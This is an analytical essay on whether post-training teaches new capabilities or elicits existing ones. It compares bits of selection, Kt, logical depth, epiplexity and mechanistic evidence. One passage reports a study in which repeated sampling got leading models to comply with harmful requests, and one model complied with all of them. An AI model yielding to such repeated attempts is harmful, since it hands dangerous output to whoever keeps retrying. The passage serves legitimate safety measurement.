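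Vergara-Browne and colleagues couldn't measure how long a program must be to solve the task without a model, because they would have to find the shortest such program. The random weights are only a partial substitute, because failure with them shows that the methods they tried didn't work, but some other short program might still solve the task.

Program length also ignores running time. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, though Aaronson puts the work at about 10⁶⁰ steps. The complexity of perfect chess is therefore low even without a model. A model that could play perfectly in a second would hardly shorten the program, so by this measure it would contain almost no information about chess. This undermines Vergara-Browne and colleagues' suggestion that releasing a model's weights doesn't make an unsafe task easier if, by their measure, the model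 contains little information about it. That would be false for any task with a short but extremely slow solution. Aaronson's version avoids the problem by comparing time and memory, and a limit on running time could repair theirs.

The comparative threshold does well on the redescription test. The task covers all its inputs at once, so counting 100 questions or 1,000 makes no difference. Changing the programming language can shift the program lengths by a constant, which matters for a difference of 1,400 bits but probably not for one of many millions. The threshold also predicts how much information is enough for somebody with the weights to adapt the model. It is only partly independent, because the task determines the program length from scratch, but somebody still has to decide how much shorter the program must be with the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose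 a single program length and score, so they report the whole curve.

### A gap in the data

Nobody would need to defend an exact threshold if behaviours fell into two well-separated groups. Suppose a model solved 60% of problems at 5 bits or less and the other 40% only at 40 bits or more. Any threshold between 10 and 35 bits would then classify every problem the same way. Li and Liu's picture of basins, tails and barriers suggests such groups, but only data could show whether they exist.

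Under repeated sampling, such a gap would appear as a plateau in pass@k. In this example, pass@k would climb to about 60% within a few hundred attempts and stay there until roughly ten billion. Published curves mostly keep rising. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues analysed attempts by the Pythia models at 128 mathematics problems and attempts to get several leading models to comply with 159 harmful requests. For nearly every model, −log(pass@k) fell in proportion to k^(−α) for some positive α.

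This was puzzling because the chance of continued failure on any single problem falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the average falls slowly because some problems always have still lower success rates. They prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(α−1) near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the power law from the same kind of distribution.

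If we convert this density to bits using p = 2^(−b), the density of problems at b bits is proportional to 2^(−αb). If α were 0.3, for example, each additional bit would contain about 81% as many problems as the one before. The number of problems declines steadily, with no obvious place for a threshold. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, didn't follow the power law, because repeated attempts got it to comply with every harmful request within the sampling budget, so its requests form a single group on the easy side.

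These results can't rule out a gap beyond the range of the experiments, and the choice of statistical model can also hide one. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the spread of difficulty by fitting a beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem. This improves predictions of pass@k, but a beta distribution has at most one peak when plotted in bits, so it could never show two groups. A better test would fit a single distribution and a mixture of two, then check which better predicts the results of further attempts. To support a general threshold, the gap would also have to appear in about the same place for different models and benchmarks. Otherwise it might only reflect the choice of problems.

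The distinction between elicitation and teaching can be real without a gap between the two. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, asking a model for a boxed answer is clearly elicitation, and fine-tuning it on the attributes of invented people is clearly teaching, even if nobody can classify every case in between.

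This reply supports the distinction, but it doesn't show that bits are the right scale for it. The number of hairs is a suitable scale for baldness because clearly bald heads have fewer hairs than heads that clearly aren't bald. Bits of selection don't always put the clear cases in the right order. If somebody tosses a coin in private and trains a model to state the result, the model learns a new fact, which takes only 1 bit. Getting a boxed answer from Lyu's larger base model without asking for one took 6.5 bits, even though the model could plainly write a box already.

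The table applies the three tests to each candidate.

| Threshold | Where it falls | Independent of the verdict? | Survives redescription? | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run's budget | 20 bits for a million attempts, 30 for a billion | Yes | Yes, because the reward defines success | Whether pass/fail training can get started |
| Actor's budget | 13 bits for 10,000 attempts, more as prices fall | Yes | Yes, if success means whatever serves the actor | What that actor can get at current prices |
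| Physical limit | About 399 bits, or 355 for a 7-billion-parameter model | Yes | No | What sampling can never reach |
| Cost with and without the model | Depends on the task | Mostly, but "far cheaper" is vague | Yes, apart from a constant | How much information is enough to adapt the model |
| Natural gap | Wherever the gap lies | Yes, if one exists | Only if the gap remains when tasks are grouped differently | Where pass@k would level off |

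## Can few bits bring a new capability, and many bits none?

Ranking by bits of selection puts the coin toss and the boxed answer in the wrong order, so no threshold can classify both correctly. Those two differ by only a few bits, so it helps to look at cases where the mismatch between bits and novelty is much larger.

### Chess and a random string

A program that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search might take only about 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, but in practice it would never finish choosing its opening move. DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, learned chess from the rules by playing against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that AlphaZero used no human games, and that both the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe. Yet it reached superhuman strength, and its network stored megabytes of information.

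By the measure of standard information theory, AlphaZero gained a major capability with very little information from outside. A training run with a fixed random seed is deterministic, and a deterministic process can't produce more information than its input and its own program contain. The results of the games add no information either, because the rules determine who won.

Counting bits of selection gives a very different figure. An untrained network plays roughly at random, so if one of 30 legal moves is good enough at each of 40 turns, selecting a well-played game takes 196 bits. Neither count includes the computation that produced the skill.

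Suppose supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to recite 1,000 random bits. Training has to supply all 1,000 bits needed to select the string, about five times as many as for the chess game, yet the model gains no other ability. Reciting the string is arguably a capability, and occasionally it would be an important one. A 256-bit encryption key is also a random string, and anyone who has it can read the files it protects. But the string contains no method for doing anything, and it is useful only if somebody has encrypted a file with it.

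### A guess and a method at ten bits

Suppose two models each solve a competition problem once in 1,024 attempts, one by guessing and the other by a valid method that it seldom tries. Reinforcement learning on this problem makes both models succeed every time, so both go from needing 10 bits of selection to needing 0. If we then change the numbers in the problem, the model that guessed still gives the old answer, which is now wrong, while the model with the method can work out the new answer.

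A defender of bits could count the bits needed for a larger behaviour, such as solving 20 versions of the problem in one conversation. Before training, the guessing model needs 200 bits for this, while the other model needs only slightly more than 10 if it uses the same approach throughout. Bits can therefore separate the two models, provided somebody has chosen a behaviour that requires the method. They can't if the second model's approach varies independently from version to version, because that model then needs 200 bits too.

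### Objections to optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, of which bits of selection are a special case, drew a similar objection. In a 2012 LessWrong discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, a commenter compared finding y, given x and the total x + y, with finding variable values that make a logical formula true. If each task requires choosing 200 binary digits and has one right answer, random guessing succeeds equally rarely at both, so both solutions represent 200 bits. But the first task is trivial subtraction, while nobody knows an efficient method for the second that works for every formula. The commenter concluded that the measure reveals little about how sophisticated an algorithm is.

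Another participant objected that the measure ignores resources, so exhaustive search would get the highest possible score. A defender replied that the measure applies to the outcome a system actually achieves. A machine that has one year to run an exhaustive search that needs a billion years achieves nothing and scores zero. The critic largely accepted this, but pointed out that the same search scores differently after ten minutes than after ten years, so somebody has to specify the limits. The defender agreed that the measure applies to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and fails for an algorithm on its own.

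Yudkowsky gave a different reply in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. A reader had compared climbing the only hill in a landscape with finding the highest of many peaks. The second seems to take a more powerful optimiser, even if both summits are equally small targets. Yudkowsky answered that the difference is in effort, which depends on the search method, while his measure only adds up probability. He also distinguished optimisation power from how impressive people find a solution. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, solved their problem once, but the machine had to find good moves in every new game. Bits of selection likewise count a method again for every question it solves.

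The measure also depends on a default distribution, which commenters debated in response to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post by MacDermott. One objected that the better we understand a system, the less its results surprise us, so somebody who knew everything would find no optimisation anywhere. A defender answered that the default probabilities assume no optimiser is present, so knowing about the optimiser doesn't change them. Another commenter imagined two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the scores differ enormously. This commenter thought finding the right default distribution was essentially the whole problem.

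Part of this difficulty doesn't arise with language models, because anyone with access can fix the prompt and decoding settings and then sample from the base model. The button example still applies. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the training data, the old opening became very improbable, but one word was still enough to bring out the ability behind it.

Counting in bits also treats every doubling of rarity alike. Raising a success rate from one in a billion to one in a million saves about 10 bits, and so does raising it from one in 1,000 to certainty. A user who makes one attempt would notice only the second change. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of an AI that would be no cause for fear because its solution, though ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, is only slightly better. One reply attributed this to the problem being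 solved. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, further search cannot add much.

MacDermott looks for a measure that accounts for the size of the improvement. One candidate assigns each outcome a utility, measured from the worst possible outcome, and calculates the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 3. The best contributes three quarters of the total, so achieving it scores −log₂(3/4), or 0.42 bits. Adding an outcome with utility −1,000 and no chance of happening raises the score to 1.58 bits. Another candidate, based on work by John Wentworth, converts utilities directly into probabilities, but then doubling every utility doubles the number of bits. The post ends without a satisfactory measure. Pass/fail rewards avoid the difficulty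 only because they treat all successes as equally good.

### Counting computation

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes running time:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ t(p) },

where p ranges over programs that print x, and t(p) is the number of steps p takes. The logarithm makes the units match. If someone who doesn't know the right program tries every program in turn, each extra bit of length doubles the number to try, and each doubling of the running time doubles the work on the right one. Kt therefore adds one bit for either.

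In a chess version of this, the task is to list strong moves for a billion positions, and any list at least as strong as AlphaZero's is accepted. The table uses rough, assumed figures. Exhaustive search takes 10⁶⁰ steps per position (Aaronson's estimate for perfect chess), self-play training takes 10²² steps in total, and a trained 100-megabyte network takes 10¹² steps per move.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | log₂ of steps | Length plus log₂ of steps |
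|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print a stored list of moves | 5 billion | 5 × 10⁹ | 32 | 5 billion |
| Run a stored network | 800 million | 10²¹ | 70 | 800 million |
| Train by self-play, then play | 80,000 | 10²² | 73 | 80,073 |
| Search exhaustively | 8,000 | 10⁶⁹ | 229 | 8,229 |

Exhaustive search has the lowest total of these programs, though nobody could ever run it. It takes 10⁴⁷ times as many steps as self-play, but this adds only 156 bits, as much as 20 characters of code. So Kt includes computation but gives it too little weight to explain what AlphaZero gained. If we instead treat the programs as given and compare only their running times, a stored network saves 159 bits relative to exhaustive search, but only 3 relative to training a new network and using it for all billion moves.

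Charles Bennett's logical depth measures how long it takes to compute a string from a short program. According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), Bennett first considered defining a string's depth as the running time of the shortest program that prints it. He then allowed any program up to s bits longer than the shortest, so that a trivial change in length couldn't change the depth dramatically. In *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines*, Vitányi (2019) gives the example of a book of theorems, which can be derived from a short list of definitions, but only slowly.

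Logical depth correctly ranks chess as deeper than the random string. The shortest way to produce a random string is to print it, which is quick, so the string is shallow. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) notes that a row of identical digits is equally shallow, whereas any short program takes appreciable time to calculate the digits of π. The shortest program in the table takes 10⁶⁹ steps, so the list of chess moves is extremely deep. But if s is 100,000 bits, the self-play program also qualifies, and the depth falls to 10²² steps.

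Depth also misses some kinds of learning. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that a highly organised object can be shallow if its organisation lies in a long description that is quick to unpack. The vocabulary of French would be an example, and a model that learned it would have gained something. The paper also notes that no program can calculate logical depth in general.

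### Structure that a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, for an observer with limited computing power. Given data X and a time limit T, consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data and sample from them within the limit. Choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

P* = argmin { length(P) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }.

The length of P* is the epiplexity, which measures the regularities worth storing in the program. The remaining expected surprise is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what the program still can't predict. For 1,000 random bits, the best program assigns every string the same probability. That program is tiny, so there is almost no epiplexity, and the entropy is 1,000 bits.

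The time limit matters for strings that only look random. A secure pseudorandom generator expands a short secret seed into a long string, so the string has a short, fast program and a low Kt. An observer without the seed can't use that program. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a string has nearly maximum entropy and almost no structure for observers limited to polynomial time.

They find a similar contrast in real data. Among web text, chess games and small images, the images contained the most total information but the least epiplexity. More than 99% of their information was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. The web text had the most epiplexity. Evidently, a model can receive many bits and learn very little structure from them.

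For the list of chess moves, epiplexity depends on how much computation the observer can do. With a limit of 10²¹ steps, the best program in the table is the stored network, at 800 million bits. If the limit is high enough to rerun AlphaZero's self-play training, the training program is enough, at 80,000 bits. With 10⁶⁹ steps, 8,000 bits are enough. So epiplexity explains how computation can create something for an observer to learn, but only for an observer who can't repeat that computation.

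Finzi and colleagues observed such a drop when they trained transformers (the usual architecture for language models) to predict a row of cells after 64 applications of a simple rule. With little computing power, the models did best by predicting the final row directly, and they learned increasingly elaborate shortcuts as computing power grew. Beyond a certain amount, models that wrote out 16 successive stages did better, and epiplexity fell abruptly. The researchers suggest that these models had learned to simulate the rule itself. They expect such drops to be uncommon in natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

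Epiplexity was designed to compare datasets, and applying it to post-training would take further work. The simpler of its two estimates adds up how far the loss is above its final value at each step of training. This is close to excess description length, except that training starts from a random network instead of a base model. Finzi and colleagues define a version that takes an existing model as given, but leave its use to later work.

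### Did training build a mechanism?

A capability might count as new if training built a computation the network didn't have, and as elicited if training strengthened an existing one. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a single autoencoder on the base model and all its reinforcement learning checkpoints together, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

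Reinforcement learning on mathematics substantially changed only about ten features. The features it strengthened mostly tracked arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps. The ones it weakened tracked things like the objects and units in a problem. The researchers then added the strengthened features to the base model's activity without any training.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | In the required format |
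|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Base with features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Accuracy changed much less when answers were scored regardless of format. According to the summary, adding the features recovers about 80% of the gain, although here it slightly outperformed the trained model. This is good evidence of elicitation, because most of the measured improvement came from presentation, which the base model could already produce when the right features were active.

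After 2,000 more steps of training, however, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues regard this as a modest but real gain in reasoning. The percentages fit a test of 120 problems. If that was the size, the gain is 13 problems, and some of it could be due to chance. Du and colleagues also identified a set of features for arithmetic reasoning. Removing these features substantially lowered accuracy, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. The reasoning apparently depends on a process that runs over many tokens, which a fixed addition can't reproduce. A fixed list of features could also miss a new computation that combines existing features differently.

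A mechanism being built is easier to see in a small network. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-layer transformer trained to turn 16 random binary digits into 16 others. Each output was 1 if an odd number of three particular inputs were 1, and 0 otherwise. The researchers drew the three inputs for each output at random for every training run, so the network's starting weights couldn't have encoded them. The loss stayed level for long periods between sudden drops. During one drop, two attention heads (the components that determine which earlier tokens the network uses) went from attending to all the inputs about equally to attending to the right ones for one output.

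Before training, each output was a coin flip, so selecting the right one took 1 bit, and selecting all 16 took 16 bits. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs out of 16, which is about 9.1 bits for each output, so specifying the whole rule takes 146 bits. Training built a mechanism for a behaviour that took only 1 bit per output, whereas the boxed answers took 6.5 bits and required no new mechanism. We therefore can't tell from the bits of selection whether training has to build a new mechanism.

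The mechanism criterion also has a problem of degree. Baherwani and colleagues also studied the Pythia language models during pre-training, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier model could do most of the task. Copying more heads gave a larger improvement. The copied patterns contained part of the solution, because they specified which tokens to attend to in that particular input. One could still say that they elicited the ability, on the grounds that the earlier model already had everything else it needed.

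Almost every new mechanism reuses old parts, so we still have to decide how much of a mechanism training must have supplied for it to count as new. A new mechanism can also leave behaviour unchanged. If a model has memorised all the sums on a test and then learns to add, its answers on that test stay the same.

### Does the gain carry over?

Another proposal is that training has taught a capability if the improvement extends to tasks outside the training. Finzi and colleagues provide a test by training models on the same chess games in two formats, one giving the moves and then the final position, the other giving the final position first. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, while predicting the moves from the position is harder and leads the model to learn more about the board. The position-first format had higher epiplexity, but the gap disappeared when the models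 were trained with little compute.

The researchers then fine-tuned models from both groups on 50,000 examples of two other tasks. The two groups did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the models trained on the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Those models seem to have learned something about positions that was useful for more than predicting moves. But this experiment compares only two formats, and Finzi and colleagues caution that more structure doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

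Transfer can show that a model has learned more than a list of answers, as in the example of the guess and the method, but it doesn't show that what transfers is new. A model trained to put its answers in a box may do so in every subject, even though it could already write a box before training. New knowledge may not transfer at all, as with the 1,000 door codes. AlphaZero's chess network learned chess but couldn't play Go, so DeepMind trained a separate network for Go.

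### One property or several?

The candidates for what makes a capability new give different answers for the same cases.

| Case | Bits of selection | Information needed from outside | Did training build a computation? | Where the gain carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed answers | 6.5 | One sentence | No | Any subject |
| 1,000 random bits | 1,000 | 1,000 bits | No, it stored a string | Nowhere |
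| Outputs that depend on three inputs | 1 per output | 146 bits | Yes | New inputs under the same rule |
| Chess through self-play | About 196 per game | The rules and a short training program | Almost certainly | New chess positions |

No single column could replace the others. The random string is new information but requires no new skill, while AlphaZero learned a new skill, chess, with hardly any outside information. "New capability" therefore seems to cover several properties that often occur together: the behaviour was improbable, the model lacked the information, finding a solution took a lot of computation, or the network had no mechanism for it. Two researchers who disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new may have different properties in mind. Du and colleagues' results fit elicitation by several of these standards. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B,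 they took 29 school-level problems that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Bits of selection still have practical advantages over the alternatives. Anyone who can sample from a model and check its answers can estimate them, at least for behaviours that aren't too rare, whereas looking for mechanisms requires access to the network's internal activity. Kt and logical depth depend on finding the best of all possible programs. Even estimating epiplexity requires training a range of models, and its more rigorous estimate typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simple one. Bits also put prompts, decoding methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on one scale, because each changes the probability of success. And they predict how much sampling a success will take,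 whether it comes from a lucky guess or a sound method.
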